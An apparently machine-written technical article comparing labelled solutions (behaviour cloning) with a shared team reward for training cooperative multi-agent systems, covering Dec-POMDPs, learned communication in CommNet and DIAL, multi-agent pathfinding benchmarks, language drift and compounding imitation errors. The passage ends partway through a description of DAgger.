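# Training cooperative agents with labelled solutions or with a shared reward: what each can and cannot teach a team

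## Two ways to teach a team of agents

A cooperative multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, called agents, that act at the same time and share one goal. The agents may be robots in a warehouse, cars at a junction, characters in a video game or programs built around language models. It is rarely practical to write out what each agent should do in every situation, so engineers train a policy, which is a rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. The policy is usually a neural network.

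Training needs a signal that separates good behaviour from bad, and two are common. Supervised learning uses labelled solutions, which record the action each agent should take in a given situation. An expert, which can be a planning program, an already trained policy or a person, produces the labels, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces them. Reinforcement learning uses a team reward instead of labels. The team reward is a single score that the environment returns for what the agents did together, and training makes actions more likely when the score that followed was better than expected.

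Either signal can produce a working team. Most differences between the two kinds of training arise because a label contains an instruction for each agent, while a team reward is a single number that all the agents share.

### The model of a team

Agents in a team often cannot see what their teammates see. Two robots pushing a box could keep each other informed, but sending messages takes time that they could spend pushing. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman used this example in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, from work that goes back to 2000) to motivate the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which became the standard model of cooperation under private information. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state of the world and the agents' actions.

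The version that Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, sets out has these parts:

- $n$ agents, and a set of states $s$, with a probability for each state of being the starting one;
- a set of actions for each agent $i$; the actions of all agents at one step form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
- a transition function $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
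- a reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, which returns one number for the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, and a function $O$ that gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action;
- a horizon (the number of steps) and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

Agent $i$ never receives $s$ itself. It has only its history $h_i$, the actions it has taken and the observations it has received, and its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. The team's policy is the product of the individual ones:

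$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

This policy is factorised, so at each step every agent draws its action independently of what the others draw. Execution is decentralised because agent $i$ needs only $h_i$ at run time. The goal is to find the joint policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

Many practical systems give the network only the latest observation $o_i$, without the history. Amato warns that such a policy can be arbitrarily worse than one with memory, although it does well where past observations add little. If every agent could see the full state, most of the difficulty would disappear, because one could solve the problem centrally and give each agent its part of the solution. Private observations rule out this shortcut, and finding the best joint policy is then provably intractable in general, even for two agents.

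### One label, one score

*Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn a plan for a whole team, made by a program that sees the entire map, into training data. The plan is a sequence of states and joint actions. Each training example pairs what one agent could have observed locally at one step, $o_i$, with the expert action the planner chose for it, $a_i^*$, so one plan yields many examples.

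Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, then trains the policy to predict $a_i^*$ from $o_i$. With $\theta$ for the network's weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the data, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}^*) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(a_i^* \mid o_i) \right]$$

The term for one agent is zero when the network gives the expert's action probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. The sum over agents follows from the factorised policy. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so $\mathcal{L}$ is exactly the negative log-probability that the team as a whole takes the expert's joint action. It also follows that small individual errors add up: if no agent's cloning loss exceeds $\epsilon$, the loss of the joint policy is at most $n\epsilon$, a bound that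 *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) uses to treat the team as a single learner. (In practice many systems average over agents, which only rescales the loss. Where actions are continuous, such as motor speeds, a squared error usually replaces the logarithm.)

Reinforcement learning by policy gradient changes the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta} \left[ \sum_{t} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t}) \, (G_t - b_t) \right]$$

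Here $a_{i,t}$ is the action agent $i$ took at step $t$, and $G_t$ is the team reward from step $t$ to the end. The baseline $b_t$ estimates how much reward the team can expect from that step on. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, compute it with an extra output on the same network, trained to predict the reward still to come. Because the baseline does not depend on the action, subtracting it does not change the average gradient, and a good baseline makes individual updates less noisy.

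The two formulas are similar, since both change the log-probability of an action. Behaviour cloning uses the expert's action and always gives it a weight of 1. The policy gradient uses the action the agent tried and weights it by a score, which can be positive or negative and is the same for every agent in the team.

Suppose a robot on a grid can move in four directions or wait, its untrained network gives each of the five options a probability of 0.2, and the right choice is to wait. One labelled example raises the network's raw score for waiting by 0.8 and lowers each of the other four by 0.2, with all changes multiplied by the learning rate. If the robot instead learns from reward, it might try moving left and the team might end with a reward of 0. With a baseline of 0.25, the update has a weight of −0.25, so it lowers the score for moving left by 0.2 and raises each of the other four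 by 0.05. This provides some evidence against moving left, but none that waiting is better than moving up. If the baseline had also been 0, the weight would have been 0 and the update would have changed nothing.

That is the favourable case, because it assumes that moving left caused the failure. If a teammate on the far side of the map had driven into a wall instead, the robot would get the same −0.25, since in this setting, as Sukhbaatar and colleagues put it, each agent receives the reward "independent of their contribution". Barto, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, pointed out that even for a single learner, a score generally reflects the consequences of everything the system has done so far, and the learner has to try alternatives and compare. In a team, the score reflects everything all the agents have done so far. Working out which agent's action raised or lowered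 it is the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists this problem among the main difficulties of the field.

With labelled solutions, each training example shows an agent which action to take, whereas a shared reward only measures how well the whole team did. But a label is only as good as the expert who provided it, and the loss penalises a good alternative as heavily as a mistake. The reward measures the outcome, so it can favour a solution that no expert would have thought of.

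Reinforcement learning also needs someone to design a reward function, whereas imitation takes its supervision directly from demonstrations, as the survey *Multi-agent Embodied AI* (2025) notes. For cars crossing a simulated junction, Sukhbaatar and colleagues subtracted 10 points from the team's reward for each collision, plus a small penalty for each car that grew with the time since it had arrived. They had to anticipate that, without the time penalty, a team that never moved would have had a perfect score.

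### Training together, acting apart

Decentralised execution restricts what agents can use at run time, but not what they can use in training, which usually happens in a simulator where everything is visible. Centralised training with decentralised execution takes advantage of this. The term has no agreed formal definition, and Amato applies it broadly, to any training that uses information or coordination the agents will lack when they act. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this approach the dominant paradigm for cooperative reinforcement learning.

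One common form is the centralised critic, a second network that takes all agents' histories and actions as input and estimates the value of the joint action. This estimate replaces $G_t$ in the policy gradient. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the critic can use all agents' information because only the policies have to run on local observations, and the critic is not used after training.

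When agents learn separately, the others are part of each agent's environment, so that environment keeps changing as they learn. The centralised critic is meant to help with this problem, but how much it helps is less settled than its popularity implies. Amato reports that centralised and decentralised critics are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions, and that they often perform alike in experiments, with the centralised one sometimes worse. *Coordination Matters* (2026) compared centralised, mixed and fully decentralised training, and none was best on every measure.

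All the agents can also share one network. Each agent feeds in its own observation and gets its own action back, and every agent's experience updates the same weights. According to *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this uses data better than separate networks do, but makes each agent's role less specialised.

Behaviour cloning also uses central information in training but not in execution, although its users seldom describe it that way. A planner that sees the whole map chooses the actions that serve as labels, and the network learns to reproduce them from local observations alone. Anything the planner knew that the agent cannot see is a possible source of error.

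This is also why engineers can train the same network either way. A policy network outputs a probability for each action, and both formulas need only the gradient of the logarithm of one of those probabilities. Switching between labels and reward changes which action's probability is used and what number multiplies its logarithm. The rest of the network, including memory and any channel through which agents exchange messages, can stay the same. Sukhbaatar and colleagues relied on this with CommNet, a network in which agents pass each other vectors of numbers before acting. They trained it on labels where they had them and on reward elsewhere, and in a small lever-pulling game they trained it both ways.

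### Multi-agent pathfinding

Much of the evidence on labelled solutions and shared rewards comes from multi-agent pathfinding (MAPF), the problem of moving many agents to their goals without collisions. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition. Each agent has a start and a target on a graph, usually a grid, and at every time step it either waits or moves to a neighbouring cell. A solution gives each agent a plan so that no two agents occupy the same cell at once. Most versions also forbid two agents from swapping cells in a single step.

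The success rate is the share of test problems in which every agent reaches its goal. For solved problems, researchers compare the makespan (the time until the last agent arrives) or the sum of all agents' travel times. When each agent sees only its surroundings (an 11-by-11 window in several recent systems), pathfinding becomes a Dec-POMDP.

Multi-agent pathfinding suits a comparison of the two training signals because labels and rewards are both available. Good central planners exist, so labels are plentiful. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues, 2026) describes a data set of about 23.5 million team situations, with roughly 750 million pairs of observation and expert action, or about 32 per situation. A simulator can immediately check whether robots have collided or arrived, and return a reward.

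### What a comparison can show

"Which signal works better?" bundles together several questions, and the answers need not agree.

The amounts of data that labels and a shared reward require are hard to compare because their examples are produced differently. A labelled example takes planner time or human attention, while an example for reinforcement learning takes a few steps of simulation. The junction-crossing teams went through about 8.6 million episodes of their own play, and MAPF-GPT, a pathfinding network that learned from labels alone, used about a billion labelled pairs. These figures count different things on different tasks, so they don't show which signal needs more data.

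Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat the demonstrator's performance as the limit on how good a team trained by behaviour cloning can become, however much data it has. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, but the existing guarantees for policy gradients cover only convergence to a local optimum, meaning a team that no small change improves. Training on labels could well produce the better team early on and then be overtaken by training on reward.

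Neither labelled solutions nor a shared reward can teach an agent to act on a fact that it cannot observe and that nobody can send it in a message. Even if the right action depends on that fact, the agent's policy does not receive it as input, so a better training signal would not help.

Labelled solutions may also not exist. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person can hardly control several robots at once, so their demonstrator controls one robot at a time while the others follow the policies they have learned so far.

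Most published results do not isolate the effect of the training signal. A clean comparison changes only the signal and keeps the task, the network and the amount of training the same. The lever game experiment comes close. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained the same models on 50,000 batches of 64 examples, once with labels and once with reward. Comparisons of whole systems change many other things along with the signal.

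Vyaltsev and colleagues report that their pathfinder LC-MAPF outperforms earlier solvers trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning. LC-MAPF has 3 million parameters, was trained on labels alone, and lets neighbouring robots exchange messages four times before each move. One of the systems it beat, the largest version of MAPF-GPT, has 85 million parameters, was also trained on labels alone, and uses no messages. Since both learned from the same signal, the gap between them must come from something else. We therefore can't assume that LC-MAPF's lead over the reward-trained systems comes only from the difference in training signal.

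The newest systems are harder still to interpret. PRIMAL3 (He, Duhan and colleagues, 2026) directs up to 100,000 agents. It learns from reward, but during training a planner supplies labels where the policy is uncertain. The robots share information over two kinds of graph, and at run time a separate procedure repairs any set of moves that would end in a collision. He, Duhan and colleagues sort learned pathfinders into those led by reinforcement learning and those led by imitation, and note that many combine the two. For systems like these, "reinforcement learning beat imitation" describes only the main training method.

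Whole-system results are useful for choosing a warehouse pathfinder, where performance matters more than a tidy explanation, but they are weak evidence about the training signal. Clean comparisons are few and mostly concern small tasks. They also depend on how "the same amount of training" is defined, since a batch of labels and a batch of scores hold very different amounts of information. A learning rate that suits one signal may also work poorly for the other.

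## One game trained both ways, and how agents learn to communicate

The lever game is a very simple coordination problem. Five agents each pull one of five levers at the same time, and the round ends. The reward is proportional to the number of different levers pulled, so the team does best when no two agents choose the same one. Sukhbaatar and colleagues made this hard by drawing the five agents at random from a pool of 500 in every round and showing each agent only its own ID number, so no agent knows who else is playing.

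About 255 billion line-ups are possible, so the agents cannot memorise them and need a general rule. One such rule is to sort the agents by ID, so that the agent with the lowest ID pulls lever 1, the next lowest pulls lever 2, and so on. The training labels came from this rule. To follow it, agent 212 needs to know how many of its four teammates have lower IDs, which it can find out only through messages.

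### Labels and reward, with and without messages

In CommNet, an agent looks up its ID in a learned table and gets back 128 numbers, which are its starting state. The network then has two communication steps, in which each agent combines its own state with the average of the other four agents' states:

$$h_i^{k+1} = f^k\left(h_i^k,\; c_i^k,\; h_i^0\right), \qquad c_i^k = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j \neq i} h_j^k$$

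Here $h_i^k$ is the state of agent $i$ at step $k$, $c_i^k$ is the average it receives, and $f^k$ is a small network that all agents share. A final layer turns the last state into a probability for each lever.

An average of the agents' messages can carry enough information for them to sort themselves by ID. Suppose each agent sent a row of 500 numbers, with a 1 at every position above its own ID and a 0 everywhere else. Agent 212 would look at position 212 of the average. If it found 0.5 there, two of its four teammates would have lower IDs, and it should pull lever 3. CommNet has only 128 numbers per message, so it has to learn a more compact encoding. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues plotted the states of a network they had trained on labels, the states varied smoothly with the ID, which suggests that the agents do send each other something like their IDs.

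The comparison network, the "independent controller", is identical except that its incoming average is always zero. Each network trained on 3.2 million rounds with the sorting labels and 3.2 million with the reward. The score is the share of the five levers that the team covered, averaged over 500 test rounds.

| | Trained on labels | Trained on reward |
|---|---|---|
| CommNet (with messages) | 0.99 | 0.94 |
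| Independent controller (no messages) | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The gap between 0.99 and 0.94 is larger than it looks, because a flawed round still scores 0.8 if four agents cover four levers and the fifth repeats one. An average of 0.94 allows mistakes in as many as 30% of rounds, while an average of 0.99 allows them in at most 5%. If the game were scored by success rate, as pathfinding is, training with labels might have come out far ahead.

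### The ceiling without messages

How well could a team do with no messages at all? If all five agents pull levers at random, any given lever stays untouched with probability $(4/5)^5 \approx 0.328$, so the expected score is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^5 \approx 0.672$$

A fixed division of the IDs does very slightly better. Let IDs 1 to 100 always pull lever 1, IDs 101 to 200 lever 2, and so on. A lever then stays untouched only if all five agents come from the other 400 IDs, and the expected score is

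$$1 - \binom{400}{5} \Big/ \binom{500}{5} \approx 0.674$$

Without messages, agents cannot do better than this. Each agent's choice can depend only on its ID and on chance, so any policy amounts to dividing the IDs among the levers or picking at random between such divisions. If the groups are unequal, the team loses more on the levers with small groups than it gains on the levers with large ones.

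Training on the sorting labels should give the same result. An agent with an ID between 1 and 100 is most likely to have the lowest ID of the five, an agent between 101 and 200 the second lowest, and so on. A network that always chose the most likely label would reproduce the equal division, and one that sampled its lever according to the correct probabilities would also average about 0.67.

The reported 0.59 is below all of these figures, including random play. Chance variation in testing is not a plausible cause, since an average over 500 random rounds has a standard error of only about 0.006. Sukhbaatar and colleagues don't explain the low score. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trained agents on reward in the same game with pools of 20 and 100 IDs. Their teams without messages scored close to random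 play, as the calculation predicts.

Taking away the messages lowered the reward-trained team's score by about 0.27, even measured against the ceiling of 0.674 instead of the odd 0.59. Switching from labels to reward lowered the score by 0.05. In this game, whether the agents could communicate mattered far more than which signal trained them.

One small game cannot settle how labels and reward compare in general, and this one is easy for both methods. Random play already earns two thirds of the maximum, and each additional distinct lever pulled raises the score, so the reward is far from sparse. The expert takes negligible computation and is always correct. It also applies the same rule in every round, so the network avoids the harder task of learning from labels drawn from several equally good solutions. The results include no measure of variation between training runs, which leaves some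 doubt about a gap of 0.05.

### How a label on an action trains a message

The agents learned to send useful messages even though the sorting labels specify only which lever each agent should pull, not what it should send.

This works because CommNet's messages are ordinary real numbers inside one large network. Training computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and it can follow that effect through the message. If agent $i$ sends message $m_i$ to agent $j$, and $L_j$ is the loss on agent $j$'s action, then the sender's weights $\theta_i$ receive the gradient

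$$\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial \theta_i} = \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial m_i} \cdot \frac{\partial m_i}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Suppose the message is a single number, currently 0.1, and the receiver can either wait or go. The receiver's raw score for waiting is twice the message, and its score for going is 0, so it waits with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.2}) \approx 0.55$. If the label is "wait", the log-probability of the right action rises at a rate of $2 \times (1 - 0.55) = 0.9$ per unit added to the message. Training therefore adjusts the sender to send a larger number the next time it observes the same thing. A large number comes to stand for "wait" because it improves the receiver's actions, without anyone choosing that meaning.

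The same route works with reward. The policy gradient multiplies the 0.9 by the difference between the score and the baseline, so a message that led to a successful wait grows, and one that led to a failed wait shrinks. The sender's update has all the noise of the receiver's and the same credit assignment problem, but the sender can learn which message works without trying out different ones.

### When messages are discrete

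Many channels carry symbols, such as bits or words. An agent produces a symbol by applying a threshold to its network's output or by making a random draw based on that output. A tiny change in the sender's weights usually leaves the symbol unchanged, so its computed effect on the receiver is zero and no gradient reaches the sender. Labels on actions then cannot train the sender unless someone also labels the messages or approximates the missing gradient.

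Training with reward can get around this by treating sending a symbol as another action, so that the agent learns by trial and error which symbols precede high scores. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested this at a simulated traffic junction, where a run fails if any cars collide. With the simplest of three network types, cars that sent discrete symbols failed in 15.8% of runs, compared with 2.2% for cars that exchanged continuous vectors and 20.6% for cars that didn't communicate. Symbols worked almost as well as vectors on an easier junction of two one-way roads, but no better than no communication on a harder layout with four junctions.

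Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, directly compared the two ways of training a sender. Both methods learn from a team reward through Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each option and the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimate. In Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), the agent treats a message as another option and learns its value from the reward that follows. In Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL), agents send real numbers during training, so the receiver's error flows back into the sender's network. At run time each number becomes a single bit, 1 if positive and 0 otherwise. DIAL also needs noise added to the numbers in training, which pushes them towards the extremes so that rounding them to bits later does little damage.

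In one test, two agents played a guessing game with pictures of handwritten digits. Each agent saw one digit and had to name the other's digit after five steps, sending one bit per step. Four of those bits arrived in time to be useful, enough to encode ten digits. Agents trained with DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, while agents trained with RIAL failed to learn the game.

The other test was a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden picks one prisoner at random to enter a room with a light switch, which is the prisoners' only means of communication. The prisoner in the room may announce that everyone has been there, and the team scores 1 if this is true and −1 if not. With three prisoners, every version of both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL was faster when all agents shared one network. With four prisoners, RIAL with a separate network for each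 agent did no better than agents that could not communicate.

Foerster and colleagues use a simple game to explain why RIAL struggles. The sender sees a random bit, the receiver sees another random bit and chooses one of two actions, and the right action depends on both bits. As long as the receiver does not know how to interpret the message, either message leads to a reward of +1 half the time and −1 half the time, for an average of 0. The sender therefore has no reason to prefer one message, and the receiver has no reason to start paying attention. Under DIAL, the sender learns how its message changed the receiver's estimate, given what the receiver saw and did. When the reward changes sign, the direction in which the message should change reverses too, and the updates no longer cancel out.

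RIAL and DIAL learn from the same reward, so their results differ because the error reaches the sender by a different path. The task also affects how much discrete messages reduce performance. In the lever game, Li and colleagues found that continuous messages did best, and 32-bit strings came closest among the discrete ones. They also found that when simulated two-legged robots carried a package together, sending one symbol from a fixed set worked about as well as sending continuous messages.

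### Pathfinders that learn to communicate from action labels

In the lever game, an expert can follow a simple rule. In multi-agent pathfinding, the expert is a central planner that doesn't use messages, so a learner has none to copy. LC-MAPF (Vyaltsev and colleagues, May 2026) shows that CommNet's way of learning messages also works with 750 million labelled actions. The network learns what to send only from how its messages affect the neighbours' moves.

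Each robot first compresses what it sees into a small set of vectors. In each of four communication rounds, it receives up to 13 messages, including its own, from robots within five cells, and uses them to produce a new message of 96 numbers. The limit is 13 because only other robots in the 12 nearest cells could collide with it on the next move. Several rounds also let information travel more than one hop, so what robot A sends to B in the first round can reach C in the second.

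On four types of map, LC-MAPF's success rate matched or beat that of every other learned pathfinder tested. Four of these had learned from labels: the largest MAPF-GPT, a fine-tuned version of MAPF-GPT, and two networks that pass messages between nearby robots, MAGAT+ and HMAGAT. DCC had learned from reward, and SCRIMP from both reward and labels. Two of the map types, a warehouse and sections of cities, looked quite different from the maps LC-MAPF had trained on.

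LC-MAPF does not lead in every comparison. On mazes, the largest MAPF-GPT had a slightly lower median solution cost, at 1.24 times that of the central planner LaCAM\*, against 1.30 for LC-MAPF. When Vyaltsev and colleagues let a central procedure repair moves that would cause collisions, the ranking changed, and MAPF-GPT solved the most problems on maps with random obstacles.

To see how much the messages contribute, they varied the number of rounds on the warehouse map. The table gives the share of 128 test problems solved.

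| Robots | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 96 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 192 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Crowded maps needed more communication rounds, but using more than four did not help. Collisions were rarest with four rounds at every team size. However, the researchers trained the network with four rounds and changed the number only at run time. The zeros in the first column therefore show how heavily this network relies on its later rounds. A network trained with one round from the start might do far better.

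Other tests support this. With 64 robots in a maze, the success rate fell from 0.87 to 0.06 when each robot could use only its own message. On maps with random obstacles, replacing half of all messages with random noise reduced the success rate of 64 robots from 0.98 to 0.77 but did not harm teams of 32 or fewer. Larger teams seem to depend more on what the robots send each other.

### Messages in human language

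No person could read LC-MAPF's messages. That may not matter in a warehouse, but it does when the team includes people. One remedy is to use labelled text to train agents to talk. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) describes an early version, in which one agent sends a symbol to help another pick out the right image. When training alternated between this game and ordinary image labelling, many of the symbols took on the meaning of the matching English word, and the agents still learned to communicate perfectly.

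When agents that have already learned a human language go on to train on reward alone, their messages move away from human usage because nothing in the reward keeps them close to it. Researchers call this language drift.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured language drift with a chain of two translators. The first agent turns French into English, and the second turns that English into German. Both agents first trained on labelled translations of talks, then trained together on image captions. In this second stage, the second agent kept learning from labels, the correct German sentences, while the first received only a reward, which rose with the probability the second agent gave to the correct German. The researchers scored the English and the German with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

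| Further training | English in the middle | German at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, first agent on reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, reward plus a check for plausible English | 21.63–25.05 | 26.88–27.67 |
| Both, reward plus checks on English and image | 23.65–26.24 | 27.82–28.08 |

Training on reward alone improved the German but made the English much worse. The first check was a language model, a network that estimates how plausible a sentence is. The ranges cover four versions of it. On its own, it would accept any fluent sentence, even one about the wrong subject, so Lee and colleagues added a second model that scored whether the English fitted the photograph. The German was better with these constraints than without them.

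The order in which agents learn from the two signals also matters. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) combines labelled language with self-play, in which a speaker and a listener practise a game with each other. In one game, the listener picks out the photograph that the speaker describes in English. Because words are discrete, the paper uses a standard approximation in which the listener receives an actual word, but the backward pass treats the speaker's choice as smooth.

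Given a fixed number of labelled examples, it was best to use all of them before self-play began. Suppose a game has ten words for ten objects, and labels exist for only four of the words. If the agents learn those four first, they work out the rest through self-play, because the game works only if each word refers to a different object. If self-play comes first, the agents invent their own complete code, and the labels then overwrite four entries in it. Two words can end up referring to the same object, which breaks the code.

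Starting with labels did not stop the drift. In the photograph game, most rounds of self-play lowered the agents' performance in English, and the next round of training on labels more than restored it. Alternating the two worked much better than training on labels first and then only by self-play. Freezing the speaker during self-play helped a little more, but Lowe and colleagues found only small differences between the alternating schedules.

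Another option is to keep the language model fixed. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) compared methods and found that fine-tuning an image-captioning network on reward damaged the structure of its sentences the most. Methods that kept the network fixed and only chose among the captions it proposed did well on every measure of drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) lets the network change, but only by imitation. The method repeatedly copies the agent, trains the copy on the task reward for a while, and then trains the original on the copy's output by supervised learning. This reduced drift and improved task performance in a small signalling game and a translation game.

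Agents that learn to act from reward can also benefit from learning labelled language at the same time. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a team reward and, in parallel, on short descriptions of what they saw, such as the direction of prey they were hunting together. The agents sent each other these descriptions. On all five tasks, they outperformed agents that invented their own messages, and their messages were about 1.2 words long on average.

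Part of the benefit did not depend on communication. On the hunting task, agents that learned to describe their surroundings but could not send messages still beat silent agents without the language training. The language labels also gave separately trained agents a common language. When the researchers mixed agents from different training runs, the language-trained teams' performance fell only moderately, and agents responded sensibly to typed words such as "north". The drawback is that someone has to write a program for each task that decides which facts to describe.

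All this leaves open whether drift is an accident of particular experiments or built into reward training. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, have a proof that bears on it, for a single language model that writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer. They define drift as the statistical distance between the model's text and human text. If the reward depends only on the answer $y$ to question $x$, the model earns

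$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(y \mid x, z)\, \pi(z \mid x)$$

where $z$ is the reasoning. Only the total matters, so the reasoning can move any distance from human language without lowering the reward. Supervised training on labelled reasoning puts a finite limit on the drift, because the loss becomes enormous if the model gives human-like text a probability near zero.

Training with a reward makes unlimited drift possible but doesn't guarantee it. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics and tested how easily other models could guess the answer from part of the reasoning. Two of the models wrote reasoning that was harder to follow when trained with a reward than when trained on labels. The third could already solve many of the problems before training, and its reasoning stayed about as readable. They conclude that drift appears when a model has to discover new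 behaviour. They also compared copies of each drifting model that had started out identical. The copies trained with a reward had more trouble following each other's reasoning than the copies trained on labels.

They also prove that any fixed limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. This seems to conflict with the translation results, where Lee and colleagues got better German by keeping the English from drifting. The two findings are compatible because the proof concerns the best score any model could reach, not how soon the limit begins to restrict improvement. The two translators scored well below the 30.73 that a single network reached after training directly from French to German, so they still had room to improve within ordinary English.

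## Learning from labelled solutions: how copying errors grow

A round of the lever game lasts one step, so a wrong pull spoils only that round. Most team tasks last many steps, and each action affects what the agents see next. Labels are more useful in longer tasks because good behaviour is harder to find by trial and error, but copying errors also do more harm.

### Why labels need few samples

Suppose three robots must each make ten moves, with five options per move, and only one of the $5^{30}$ (about $9 \times 10^{20}$) combinations of moves succeeds. A team that learns only whether it succeeded has to find that combination by chance before it can learn much. One demonstration contains 30 labels, one for each correct move. Real tasks usually have many solutions, so the difference is rarely this large, but labels always remove the need to search for a solution.

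Labels also carry more information. A label that picks one of five actions carries at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, while a success-or-failure score carries at most 1 bit for the whole episode. With 32 robots and 100 steps, that is up to about 7,400 bits against 1. (These are upper limits. Most moves in an open warehouse are obvious, and consecutive steps look much alike, so the useful amount is smaller.)

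Cloning also removes the credit assignment problem. Each agent has its own term in the loss at each step, so a crash by robot 12 doesn't change robot 7's update.

The planner or person who made the labels still had to do the search. But even a learner that still has to search benefits from knowing where an expert goes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares this knowledge to having waypoints along the shortest path through a maze.

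However, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2024), in *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, observe that behaviour cloning often needs a lot of data to work well, which they attribute to compounding errors.

### How one mistake leads to others

Ordinary supervised learning assumes the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. A policy that acts breaks this assumption because its actions affect what it sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

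To see why, suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert at step $t$, in situations the expert visits, and let $e$ be the average of $e_t$ over all steps.

1. Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would do, so it sees the same kinds of situations. The probability that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$.
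2. After that mistake, the learner may be somewhere that no training example covers. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, which is $T - t + 1$ steps.
3. Adding up the possible moments for the first mistake gives

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; e\,T^2$$

Doubling the length of the task doubles both the learner's chances to make a mistake and the number of steps a mistake can affect. With $T = 100$ and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10 steps' worth of extra cost. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected extra cost would be 0.1.

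The bound is a worst case, but some tasks reach it. Driving on a race track with no barriers comes close, because a car that leaves the track cannot get back.

### From one agent to a team

A team departs from the expert's joint action as soon as any one agent does. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of $N$ agents errs at rate $e$, the team errs at a rate of at most $Ne$, and the extra cost to the team is at most

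$$N e\,T^2$$

The union bound holds even if the agents' mistakes are related, but the figures in the table are for independent mistakes, again over 100 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand per robot per step. The third column gives the average number of steps lost if the first departure from the plan ruins the rest of the episode.

| Robots | Chance that no robot departs from the plan | Steps lost if any departure is fatal | Bound $NeT^2$ |
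|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 45% | 31 | 80 |
| 32 | 4% | 71 | 320 |

The last bound is useless, because the total cost of a 100-step episode cannot exceed 100. The second column is more informative. If 32 robots used a network that is right 99.9% of the time, they would almost never follow the expert's plan to the end. By the union bound, an accuracy of about 99.998% per robot would be enough for them to do so in at least 95% of episodes.

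Real teams do better than this table predicts, for two reasons. Robots that share a network tend to make the same mistakes in the same places, so their errors are concentrated in fewer episodes. Most departures from the labelled solution are also harmless, since a robot that waits one step too long usually only arrives one step late. How much copying errors hurt a cloned team therefore depends heavily on how easily it can recover from them.

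### DAgger: labels where the learner goes

If the trouble comes from situations the training data lack, one remedy is to collect labels in those situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Let the expert perform the task, record its actions and train a first policy on them.
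2. Let the current policy perform the task and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those situations.
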